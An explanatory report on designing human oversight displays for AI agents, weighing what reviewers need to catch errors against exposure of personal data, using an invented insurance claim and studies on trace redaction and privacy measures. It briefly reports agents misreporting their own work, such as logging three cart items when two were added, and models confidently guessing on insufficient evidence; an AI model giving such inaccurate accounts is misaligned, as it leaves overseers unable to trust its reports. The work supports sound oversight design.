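# Balancing what reviewers need to see against data exposure in AI oversight displays

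## What an oversight display shows, and to whom

An oversight display is the screen or report a person uses to judge what an AI system has done or proposes to do. That person, the reviewer, then approves, rejects or corrects the system's work. The AI system under review is the agent, a program built on a language model that acts through tools such as databases, e-mail or payments. Companies use agents for work like settling insurance claims and answering customers, so the display often contains data about people who have no part in the review, such as a patient, a policyholder or someone who told a chatbot about a divorce.

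If an oversight display leaves out too much, the reviewer cannot tell a right action from a wrong one, and errors pass. In a study of approval screens, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants judged agents' requests, and most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from giving them the evidence at all. A display that shows too much exposes private facts that the reviewer does not need, and some of those facts can then reach the agent through the reviewer.

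### What reviewers do

Some reviewers see an agent's action before it is taken. The agent drafts the action, such as an email or a payment, and waits for a person to respond. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them use this kind of approval step. None of the 21 relied solely on a language model to decide whether an action was safe.

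*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says an oversight display should contain a plain-language summary of the action, a signal of how hard it would be to undo, and an expandable panel with the agent's reasons and earlier steps. Below these, the reviewer can approve, reject or modify the action. Choosing "modify" opens an editor for changing the action's details before it goes ahead. The guide's sample summary is only one line long but includes someone's e-mail address.

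An oversight display can show a lot of information without showing what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) sorted 290 reports about agents working on users' files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves any code inside the script. In coding tools like these, reviewers are usually users looking at their own files, so data exposure hardly matters. It starts to matter when the reviewer works for a company and the data describe its customers.

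Other reviewers read the trace, the record of the agent's steps, tool calls, inputs and outputs, after the work is done. They want to find out whether the result was right and, if not, where the work went wrong. High volume pushes companies towards this kind of checking. The insurer Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet-insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, so people can check those claims only afterwards.

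Some reviewers grade chatbot conversations. They read what a user typed and what the chatbot replied, then score the reply so that the developer can train the model to answer better. The score does not decide whether a particular payment or e-mail goes out, but these reviewers may see more intimate material than a claims handler does, because people tell chatbots things they would not be asked to put on a form.

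### Four parties and two leaks

An oversight display involves two parties besides the reviewer and the agent: the data subject and the exporter. The data subject is the person the displayed data are about, who normally does not see the display and may not know it exists. The exporter is a trusted program, outside the agent, that turns the full record into what the reviewer sees. It carries out every choice to hide, blur or reveal a field.

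*Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exporter this role in a benchmark built on synthetic customer data. In one case, a workflow should have delivered 64 records belonging to customer A, but a faulty filter selected customer B, and the output held 16 of B's records instead. Whoever diagnoses the fault needs to know whether the records belong to the customer in the request, but not who that customer is. The benchmark used diagnostic programs as readers, so it does not measure how well people would do with the same display, but a human reader wouldn't need the customer's identity to diagnose the fault either.

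The exporter has to be separate from the agent because an agent that has confused two customers will, if it writes its own report, describe the wrong customer's records as the right ones. A separate program reading the underlying record does not inherit that mistake, though it can make its own. The same concern applies to any summary a reviewer cannot check, so *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends linking every claim in a summary to evidence the reviewer can inspect.

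Data can leak to the reviewer, which is the leak most people think of. It is measured by exposure, which is what a reader can learn about a data subject from the display, whether or not the reader uses it. A diagnosis shown to a claims handler counts as exposed even if the handler scrolls past it.

Data can also leak from the reviewer to the agent, because the reviewer often sees more than the agent does. A company may give the agent only the fields its task requires but give the reviewer the whole file to check the agent's work against. When the reviewer types a reason for a rejection or changes a value in the "modify" editor, facts from the file can enter the text that the agent works from next. The agent may then include them in an e-mail or in a query to an outside service.

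Chatbot users' data can be exposed through training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, giving a reply a thumbs up or down allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out. OpenAI adds that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. The rating comes from a user rather than a hired reviewer, but the example shows how judging one reply can make the rest of the conversation available too.

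### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media on 14 September 2026, describes such a review using leaked documents and real prompts. It reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors, under the codename Project Lily, to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and to rate and critique the chatbot's replies. According to the documents, the contractors train ChatGPT not to present itself as human and to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI had a pressing reason to reduce sycophancy, because several lawsuits blame that trait in an earlier model for users' suicides.

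The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before a conversation reaches them, but concedes that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, identifies the tool as Privacy Filter, a model that masks personal data in text. Constantin also reports that, above the prompt, reviewers can see a summary of the user's "memories", which sometimes indicates what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Within days, two users filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about how private their chats are, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

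In the terms above, ChatGPT is the agent and the contractor is the reviewer. The filter and whatever software assembles the screen are the exporter. The data subjects include the user and anyone the user wrote about, such as a sick parent or a colleague. Hiding the username does not protect these other people.

A contractor can judge whether a reply flatters the user without knowing the username, so hiding it does not hurt the review. The contractor does need the substance of the conversation. If a user says they plan to stop taking a medicine and the chatbot applauds, how bad that reply is depends on which medicine it was. Whether to show the memories summary is harder to decide. It may reveal the user's home region, but where the chatbot drew on those memories in its reply, a reviewer without them could not tell an apt personal remark from an invented one.

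According to OpenAI's help page on consumer data, authorised staff and outside providers may read user content for four purposes: investigating abuse or security incidents, answering support requests, handling legal matters, and improving models unless the user has opted out. The company limits access to people who need to know and logs all access. That test is sensible, but what people need to know depends on the purpose. An investigator looking into a stolen account may well need the username, while someone grading responses for flattery does not, so a single display for all four purposes would show most of its readers too much.

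Other companies are in the same position as OpenAI. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who switch the setting on, and says it removes account identifiers first. A year earlier, *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) relayed reports from Meta contractors that chats contained phone numbers and email addresses. Two workers said they had seen selfies. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company deliberately limits the personal information contractors see, but permits access to some of it for projects on personalisation. The two accounts are compatible, because contractors can still see a good deal of personal information under such a limit.

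### What statisticians bring to the problem

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods that statistical offices use to publish results from confidential records, such as censuses, surveys and administrative files, without letting readers identify the people in them. Two of its basic tools are suppression, which withholds a value entirely, and coarsening, which shows a less precise version of it, such as a range instead of an amount. Statistical offices can obscure individual details with little loss because readers of a published table want to know about groups. The reviewer using an oversight display has to judge one person's case, and suppressing or coarsening the wrong detail hides the error as well as the person's identity. However, a company has more control over a display than an office has over a published table, which anyone can read and nobody can recall. The company knows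 who the reviewer is, and can bind them by contract, log their access and release further details one at a time.

### An insurance claim

This report uses one invented case from here on. An insurer's AI agent has processed a medical claim and proposes to pay it. The record holds the policyholder's name, birth date, postcode and diagnosis. It also holds an invoice for €1,240, a proposed payment of €1,420, a policy limit of €2,000 and the payee's bank account. A reviewer at the insurer must approve or stop the payment.

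The agent has swapped two digits in the amount and would overpay by €180. An automatic check against the policy limit would not detect this, since both amounts are below €2,000. In a claim like this, the payee could also be another policyholder with the same surname, or the policy might not cover the treatment.

Allianz already works in a similar way. In Project Nemo, which it launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims over food spoiled in power cuts, seven AI agents check the cover, the weather, signs of fraud and the amount. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, an audit agent then summarises all the agents' decisions for a person, who decides on the payment. That person relies on one part of the AI system for evidence about the other parts. A separate exporter would remove that dependence. In its March 2026 account, Allianz mentions experienced claims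 handlers only for potential rejections. If people see only those, they would not see a mistaken approval, like the one in the invented claim, before the payment was made.

The fields in the claim differ in how they can expose somebody. An identifier names one person directly. A quasi-identifier, such as a postcode or birth date, identifies someone only in combination with others. Many people share one of these, but very few share both. A sensitive attribute is a fact that must not be tied to the person, whether or not it helps identify them.

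| Field | In the example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Name | the policyholder's full name | identifier |
| Payee account | the account that would receive the money | identifier |
| Birth date | day, month and year | quasi-identifier |
| Postcode | the policyholder's home area | quasi-identifier |
| Diagnosis | the condition treated | sensitive attribute |
| Invoice | €1,240 | quasi-identifier for some readers |
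| Proposed payment | €1,420 | quasi-identifier for some readers |
| Policy limit | €2,000 | a contract term, shared by many policyholders |

The amounts are hard to classify in this scheme. Most readers couldn't tell from €1,240 who the patient is, but a bookkeeper at the clinic that issued the invoice might recognise the amount at once. Xu and colleagues similarly found that even a count of database rows could single out a customer to an attacker who already knew how many rows each customer had. Whether a field is a quasi-identifier therefore depends partly on what its reader already knows.

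A filter built to detect identifiers can miss sensitive attributes, and vice versa. According to OpenAI, the released version of Privacy Filter masks eight categories of data, including names, addresses, dates and account numbers, but none is for health information. It would probably mask the name in this claim and leave the diagnosis visible.

Both leaks can occur in this one claim. Suppose the money is about to go to the wrong policyholder, who has the same name as the patient. A reviewer who sees the full record sees the patient's diagnosis and the account number of a second data subject, who never made this claim. Suppose also that the insurer had withheld the patient's birth date and diagnosis from the agent. If the reviewer rejects the payment and, to help, identifies the right person by birth date and illness, the reviewer gives the agent the data the insurer had withheld.

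## What a reviewer must see to catch an error

An insurer has to know which fields of a claim the reviewer needs before it can decide which ones to hide. An oversight display is *sufficient* for a decision if any two cases that look identical on it deserve the same verdict. Formally, if D(c) is what the display shows of case c and V(c) is the right verdict, then D(c) = D(c′) must imply V(c) = V(c′) for every pair of cases c and c′. If a display is not sufficient, at least two cases that deserve different verdicts look the same, and even a perfectly attentive reviewer can only guess between them.

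Proving a display insufficient takes only one such pair. Proving it sufficient means ruling out every pair among the cases the insurer considers possible.

### Three errors in the insurance claim

In the invented claim, the agent proposes to pay €1,420 on an invoice for €1,240. If the display shows only the proposed payment and the €2,000 policy limit, this claim looks the same as one with an invoice for €1,420, which the reviewer should approve. Adding the invoice amount would let the reviewer tell them apart. The patient's name, birth date and diagnosis wouldn't help, because they stay the same when the agent swaps two digits.

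Now suppose the amount is right, but the money is about to go to another policyholder who has the same name as the patient. If the display shows only the patient's name and the payee's name, the reviewer will see two matching names, as with a correct payment. Adding the payee's account number does not help on its own, because the reviewer cannot tell whose account it is. The reviewer also needs the account number on file for the patient, or the result of a check that compares the two numbers.

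To catch a claim for a treatment the policy does not cover, the reviewer needs to see the diagnosis and the policy's terms. Without the diagnosis, a covered and an excluded treatment at the same price look identical. Of the three errors, this is the only one for which the reviewer needs the sensitive attribute, and the exporter does not have to show it on every claim. If the invoice and payment amounts differ, the reviewer should stop the payment whatever the diagnosis is, so the exporter could compare the amounts first and show the diagnosis only when they match.

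Under this strict definition, a single pair of look-alike cases makes a display insufficient, however rare those cases are. An insurer may reasonably tolerate a few such pairs. The definition also depends on which errors the insurer has thought of, so a display that is sufficient for these three errors may be insufficient for a fourth.

### Detection, localization and correction

Whether a display is sufficient depends on what the reviewer has to decide. Detection means noticing that something went wrong, which is all a reviewer needs to stop a payment. Localization means finding the step where it went wrong, and correction means working out what the agent should have done.

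A reviewer can find the swapped digits by comparing the invoice with the payment, but can't tell from these where the swap happened. The agent may have misread the scanned invoice, or read it correctly and entered the wrong amount in the payment form. An engineer would fix these faults in different places and needs the intermediate steps of the trace to tell which one occurred. To correct the payment, the reviewer only has to copy the amount from the invoice. Correcting a wrong payee takes more information. Knowing that two accounts don't match is enough for a reviewer to stop the payment, but somebody then has to supply the right account, which can expose an identifier that wasn't needed to detect the error.

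Engineers also have to agree on what "the step where it went wrong" means. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component meant to catch mistakes misses one, the decisive step is that component's miss, because the system could have recovered until then. If the insurer runs an audit agent that compares invoices with payments, for example, the decisive step in the overpaid claim is the audit agent's failure to catch the overpayment, even though another component swapped the digits. An engineer looking for the original error needs to find a different step, which requires different evidence.

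### How localization fails when detection succeeds

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) measured the gap between detecting an error and locating its source. They generated 312 synthetic traces and had five language models read them. In each run, a chain of software components had to update one record, such as a support ticket or an order, and a final check compared the result with the task. 96 runs were correct, and in the other 216 Zhu and Pu planted a reference to the wrong record in one of nine components, such as planning or memory. The reference was valid, so nothing failed at that point. Some steps later, the system looked up the reference and updated the wrong record without an error, and only the final check reported a failure. The mix-up of customers A and B in Xu and colleagues' paper was a similar fault.

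The faulty traces come in 108 pairs. Both traces in a pair have the same task and ending, but the wrong reference enters at a different component in each. Zhu and Pu rendered every run in six views, from the full trace down to a bare skeleton of events. Because each view shows the same run, any difference in a model's answers comes from what the view contains.

With the full trace, the models' F1 scores for detecting faults ranged from 99.3% to 100%. F1 combines the share of faults a model catches with the share of its alarms that are justified. The models varied much more in identifying the step where a fault began. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named the right step in 97.2% of the faulty runs, while Qwen 3.7 Max did so in 33.8%.

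With three of the reduced views, models still detected errors, with F1 between 99.5% and 100%, but none found the origin step more than 0.5% of the time. At least 97.9% of the answers instead named the step that updated the wrong record, where the damage first showed. One of these views kept metadata such as event types, statuses and tool names. The other two kept only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, which are standards for recording what software and AI applications do.

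These detection scores are less impressive than they look, because every faulty run ended in a failed check and the reduced views still showed that check's status. A model could detect the fault by reading that one field. No field reveals the error in the overpaid insurance claim. The payment goes through and every step is marked successful, so someone has to notice the error without a warning.

To find out what localization depends on, Zhu and Pu sorted the fields into seven groups and removed them in turn, using 216 of the traces. The table gives the results of removing six of the groups from the full trace. Each range runs from the weakest model to the strongest.

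| Group removed | What the group contains | Origin step found |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.3–100% |
| Decision content | the reference a component chose | 0% |
| Provenance | the registry that links each reference to a record | 9.0–66.0% |
| Verifier evidence | the record expected and the record changed | 39.6–99.3% |
| Terminal status | success or failure, and error messages | 41.0–100% |
| Propagation relations | which step passed data to which | 56.2–100% |
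| Tool and state information | what tools received, returned and changed | 81.2–100% |

The remaining group is identity, which here means the name and role of a software component, not a person. Zhu and Pu isolated its effect on a smaller display. The models found the origin in 86.1% to 100% of cases when the display showed identity, decision content, provenance and verifier evidence, but in only 5.6% to 61.8% when identity was removed. A component's name does not expose any data subject, so an exporter can keep it without reducing privacy.

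The models' score of zero without decision content is partly a result of how Zhu and Pu built the test. Removing that content makes the two traces in each pair identical, so no reader could expect to be right about more than half of the traces. The models did worse because 98.1% of their answers named the step that looked up the bad reference instead of the earlier step that chose it.

The result for tool and state information is the most useful for data exposure, because tool inputs and outputs are likely to contain customer data. Removing them did not hurt the performance of four of the five models. Zhu and Pu suggest that detail from late in a run can draw a model towards a later event. However, the planted fault was always a reference to the wrong record. If an agent swaps two digits, the evidence is in the tool inputs, and an exporter that removed them would hide the error. An insurer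 therefore has to choose which fields to show with particular errors in mind.

### Identical traces with different causes

Zhu and Pu also tested whether models recognise when a display shows too little. They took 72 pairs of traces in which the fault had entered at different steps, then hid fields until the two traces in each pair were identical. The instructions allowed the models to answer that the evidence was insufficient, which was the only justified answer.

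When the display held very few fields, no model ever named an origin. When it held many fields but not the deciding one, Claude Opus 5 named an origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all cases. This is probably because a nearly empty display looks incomplete, while a detailed one looks sufficient. Every hidden field carried a visible redaction mark, but the marks alone did not stop the models from guessing.

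When Zhu and Pu instead asked the models to rule out other possible origins before answering, the rate of unjustified answers fell to zero for Claude Opus 5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.9% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still answered every time. The instruction also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to answer more of the cases that did have an answer, up from 24.3% to 34.0%.

Real traces are much harder to diagnose than these synthetic ones. Zhu and Pu gave the same five models 218 real failures that Chen and colleagues had collected. The models found the decisive step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of them when the contents were visible, and in none when the contents were redacted. Chen and colleagues tested their own diagnostic program on 220 failures from three agent systems. When they removed each step's inputs and the background information about the system, the program's accuracy fell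 from 30% to 17% for the step and from 66% to 54% for the component responsible. They also judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of 184 older logs, which recorded only what each component had produced.

### Errors that people miss with the evidence in front of them

Even when a display shows enough to catch an error, a person still has to notice it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent ran in Magentic-UI, a research interface that lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots.

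In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right figure. Participants complained that the traces were long and repetitive.

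In another task, the agent was ordering a pizza and logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two items. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the error, because the log would have looked the same if the agent had added all three. A display that shows every line the agent wrote can therefore still be insufficient if nobody has checked those lines against what happened.

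The second study compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants identified it as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used different tasks for each design, so part of the gap may come from the tasks. But several participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides the process.

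For the third study, the researchers attached the checklist and assumptions to the full trace and linked each item to the evidence. They compared this interface with the original one. Every participant judged two right and two wrong answers with each interface.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
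| Average confidence when participants missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface, compared with 35 with the other. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. The gain in speed is uncertain with so few people, because its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in participants' confidence only just excludes zero.

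That rise is worrying because it occurred when participants were wrong. One possible cause is the green ticks that marked requirements as met. The researchers prepared these ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick. A separate exporter would not copy the agent's mistakes, though a reviewer could still trust its ticks too much.

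The habits behind these results also appear in ordinary work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and those who looked at its log mostly skimmed it. When they reviewed finished work, many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Relying on the plan would not expose the error in the overpaid claim, because a plan to pay the invoiced amount would look correct.

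### The argument for showing everything

A display that is sufficient only for the errors its designers had in mind may hide others, which is a reason to show reviewers the whole record. This argument starts from the premise that nobody can list an agent's possible errors in advance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes this point. Developers build agents to work flexibly across many situations without step-by-step instructions, so testing before release cannot cover every sequence of actions. The paper adds that people who check only an agent's final output will miss some of its errors. Both points are hard to dispute, and the failures in output-only logs support the second.

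Any hidden field might therefore be the one a reviewer needs to catch an error. If the agent confuses a father and son who share a name and an address, the birth date in the insurance claim may be the only field that separates them, even though it seems irrelevant to the payment. One objection is that almost any field matters in some imaginable case, so such examples don't show an insurer how often a field matters. Showing reviewers a field that reveals one error in a million claims would expose a million people's data to catch that error.

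The argument's weakest point is its assumption that a reviewer who sees the field that reveals an error will notice it. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study had the full trace, the screenshots and a browser to check the facts, yet they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers. Mitchell and colleagues do not conclude that reviewers should see everything, because agents produce steps faster than people can follow and constant requests for approval wear down reviewers' attention. Adding a field to catch one rare error also makes every other field slightly harder to find.

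A company can also keep the full record but hide some fields, and let the reviewer open them when something looks odd. Defenders of full display can reasonably object that reviewers open a field only if they already suspect something, and a hidden field can't prompt that suspicion. The insurer could partly address this by having someone read the complete record for a small random sample of claims. This would reveal new kinds of error, and the insurer could add the fields that show them to the ordinary display.

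### When hiding facts improves judgement

Forensic studies suggest that extra facts can mislead a reviewer, so showing everything may also harm the decision. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which researchers gave fingerprint examiners prints they had already judged, but led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. In another study, DNA analysts formed different opinions of the same sample if they knew that a suspect had accepted a plea bargain. A systematic review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, that showed an influence of confirmation bias.

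Some crime laboratories therefore withhold information that examiners do not need for the task. Critics argue that context makes examiners more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who built a probability model of forensic decisions. In the model, irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, which can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. The model shows only how this harm could arise, but the experiments with examiners found that irrelevant information does sway real judgements.

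Relevant information can bias examiners too, but they need it to do their work. Linear sequential unmasking deals with this by controlling the order in which examiners see information. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the questioned document before seeing a sample of the suspect's writing. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method that ranks relevant information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is, and starts with the least biasing and most objective. *Biased and Biasing* recounts that the FBI moved towards such an order after it wrongly matched a fingerprint to a man named Brandon Mayfield. Investigators blamed that error partly on circular reasoning, in which the suspect's print shaped what examiners saw in the evidence.

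Prosecutors who decide whether to charge someone are closer to claims reviewers, because both judge a person's case largely from a written file. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, tested race-blind charging at a large American district attorney's office. Their software masked race, places and some physical descriptions in police reports, and replaced each name with a label such as "Victim 1" so the story stayed readable. Prosecutors made a preliminary decision from the masked report, then a final one after seeing the full file, and had to explain any change.

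Prosecutors eventually charged 57% of cases with a masked review and 52% of cases without one. After adjusting for differences between the cases, the researchers found no significant effect. They had expected little change because the office's earlier decisions showed little sign of racial bias. The pilot therefore could not show whether masking helps where bias is common.

The changes between the two decisions are better evidence of whether the masked report was sufficient. Prosecutors reversed 144 of 416 preliminary decisions, or 35%. They dropped 95 cases that they had meant to charge, and charged 49 that they had meant to dismiss. These reversals suggest that the masked report was not sufficient for a final decision, and the office never used it for one. They do not show that the masking removed anything essential, because the full file contained photographs, videos and later reports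 as well as the masked words.

California has since required all its prosecutors to make a race-blind first decision. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the part of the report submitted for this first review to be "sufficient to perform that review". The prosecutor who makes the first decision must not know the redacted facts. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports that at least half of the state's prosecutors' offices use a redaction program called bc2, which handled at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

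Walia and colleagues, who developed bc2, estimated how much a redacted report still reveals about race. They used language models and statistics to rank 1,445 police reports by how likely the arrested person was to be non-White. On their scale, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. Full reports scored 0.82. The redactions required by law lowered the score to 0.70, and also hiding locations and further physical descriptions lowered it to 0.63. Some clues have to stay, such as a victim's exact words, which may hint at race through dialect but which the prosecutor may need to judge the case.

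It is less clear that masking makes charging fairer. Walia and colleagues have finished a randomised trial of its effect on charging decisions, but their paper does not give the results. They also suggest that prosecutors may guess the masked information. In a county where most arrested people come from one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor may assume every masked suspect belongs to it and treat all of them more harshly.

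The agent's recommendation in an oversight display resembles the confession in the fingerprint study because it gives reviewers an answer before they have looked at the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own. The forensic and charging studies did not involve AI agents, so an insurer would have to test whether a different order helps its reviewers. For the invented claim, the exporter could first show the invoice and the proposed payment and prompt the reviewer to say whether the two match. The agent's explanation would appear only after the reviewer had answered, and a reviewer who then changed the answer would have to give a reason.

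## How data exposure is defined and measured

Different displays can each be enough for the same decision. A reviewer could spot two swapped digits on a screen that shows only the invoice and the proposed payment, or on one that shows the whole file. To choose between them, the insurer has to measure how much data each one exposes.

### Identity, attributes and links

Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, distinguish two ways a record can expose someone. Identity disclosure happens when a reader works out which person a record describes. Attribute disclosure happens when a reader can infer something about a person, such as a diagnosis, more accurately than before. Linkage, a further kind of exposure, happens when a reader learns that two records concern the same person.

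Identity disclosure usually leads to attribute disclosure, because a reviewer who knows whose claim it is can read the rest of the claim. It can also occur without attribute disclosure, as when a reviewer recognises a colleague's claim for a broken wrist but learns nothing new because she had already told the reviewer about it. Linkage can also occur alone. When an eye test and a dental check-up appear under the same pseudonym, the reviewer knows that one person had both, but not who that person is.

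Attribute disclosure can occur without identity disclosure. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of EU data protection authorities, give the example of a staff survey in which a line manager sees only how many team members chose each score from 1 to 5. Everyone took part, and nobody gave a score above 3. Even without names, the manager learns that every member of the team has a critical view of the company's culture, though no answer can be matched to a person.

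The guidelines treat data as anonymous if no record is unique, no record can be linked to another about the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual. Data that fail any of these tests need further analysis. According to *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, the linkage test concerns records in different datasets. The EU's 2014 opinion on anonymisation also covered links within a single database, as Bloomberg Law's *The EU Article 29 Working Party's Opinion on Privacy and Anonymity* explains. The older wording suits a review queue better because all the claims in the queue come from the same insurer.

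Hiding names is not enough to meet this standard. The EDPB considers a person identified once somebody can distinguish them from others and so treat them differently, which a pseudonym that follows a policyholder from claim to claim can allow. The draft also takes the company's perspective when assessing anyone who processes data on its behalf, so an outside contractor reviewing claims for the insurer would be handling personal data even with every name hidden, because the insurer still knows who the claimants are. These rules may change, as the draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

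### Counting the people a record could describe

The anonymity set is the group of people who could be the person described, given what the display has shown. A table is *k-anonymous* if every record shares its quasi-identifier values with at least k − 1 other records. *ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, sets out this definition formally. If each record in a k-anonymous table belongs to a different person, every anonymity set has at least k members.

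The eight claims below are invented, and each comes from a different policyholder.

| Claim | Birth year | Postcode | Shown to the reviewer | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1981 | 10435 | 1980s, 1043* | depression |
| 2 | 1984 | 10437 | 1980s, 1043* | depression |
| 3 | 1986 | 10437 | 1980s, 1043* | depression |
| 4 | 1989 | 10439 | 1980s, 1043* | depression |
| 5 | 1952 | 10435 | 1950s, 1043* | gastric ulcer |
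| 6 | 1955 | 10439 | 1950s, 1043* | asthma |
| 7 | 1957 | 10437 | 1950s, 1043* | fracture |
| 8 | 1958 | 10435 | 1950s, 1043* | diabetes |

With exact birth years and postcodes, every claim is unique and k is 1. If the exporter shows only the birth decade and the first four digits of the postcode, the claims fall into two groups of four, and k is 4. A reviewer who knows a neighbour's birth year and postcode can then pick out the neighbour's claim with at most 1/k, or 25%, confidence.

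An oversight display usually shows one claim at a time, so the exporter has to count matching claims among all those that could have reached the reviewer, not just those on the screen. Every extra field can reduce the number of matches. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. It adds that records with more attributes are more likely to be unique. An agent's trace can be a very long record, and coarsening the birth date achieves little if the trace also quotes an e-mail about the patient's twins and their skiing accident.

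### When everyone in the set has the same diagnosis

Suppose the reviewer's neighbour was born in 1984, lives in postcode 10437 and has made one of these claims. The reviewer can't tell which of claims 1 to 4 is the neighbour's, but all four are for depression, so the reviewer learns the diagnosis with certainty. The 25% limit on identity disclosure still holds, but attribute disclosure is complete.

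Everyone in a group can have the same diagnosis by chance, even in a large table. Machanavajjhala and colleagues consider 60,000 records with three possible diagnoses, sorted into groups of five. If the diagnoses are equally common and unrelated to the other fields, about 148 groups will contain only one diagnosis, which reveals the diagnoses of about 740 people.

Their remedy, *l-diversity*, requires each group to contain at least l "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute, which in the simplest version means l different values. The group from the 1980s has only one diagnosis, so it fails for any l above 1. If the exporter instead shows the exact postcode and hides the birth year, every group has at least two different diagnoses. But two of the three people in postcode 10437 have depression, so a reader who knows the neighbour lives there can still guess depression with 67% confidence.

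Li and colleagues found two further weaknesses in l-diversity. Suppose 1% of the people in a table have a virus, and one group is half positive and half negative. The group satisfies 2-diversity, but a reader who knows someone is in it can raise their estimate of that person's chance of infection from 1% to 50%. Different values can also mean nearly the same thing. If a group's diagnoses are gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer, a reader still learns that everyone in it has a stomach disease.

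Their own measure, *t-closeness*, compares the mix of values in each group with the mix in the whole table. The distance between the two mixes must not exceed a threshold t. Li and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Under this measure, a salary of €3,000 is closer to €4,000 than to €11,000. If all diagnoses are treated as equally different from one another, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each diagnosis's share in the group and its share in the whole table. The next table applies all three measures to the eight claims.

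| Shown to the reviewer | Smallest set (k) | Fewest diagnoses in a set (l) | Most confident guess of a diagnosis | Largest distance from the whole table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact year and postcode | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.88 |
| Decade and 1043* | 4 | 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Exact postcode only | 2 | 2 | 67% | 0.42 |
| Neither | 8 | 5 | 50% | 0 |

Showing only the postcode gives a worse k than showing the decade and a shortened postcode, but it protects the diagnosis better, so an insurer that tracked only k would choose the wrong display. The group from the 1950s has four different diagnoses but is also 0.50 away from the whole table, because a reader learns that nobody in it has depression, the most common diagnosis.

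Diversity and closeness are most useful when a reader sees a list, such as a queue of claims or a sample for an audit. They can't protect a single claim shown with its diagnosis to someone who recognises the patient. The only protection then is an anonymity set large enough to keep the reader from recognising the patient.

### How exposure adds up over many cases

A reviewer who reads the eight claims one after another has seen the whole table, even if each screen showed only one. Measuring each display separately therefore understates what the reviewer knows by the end of the week.

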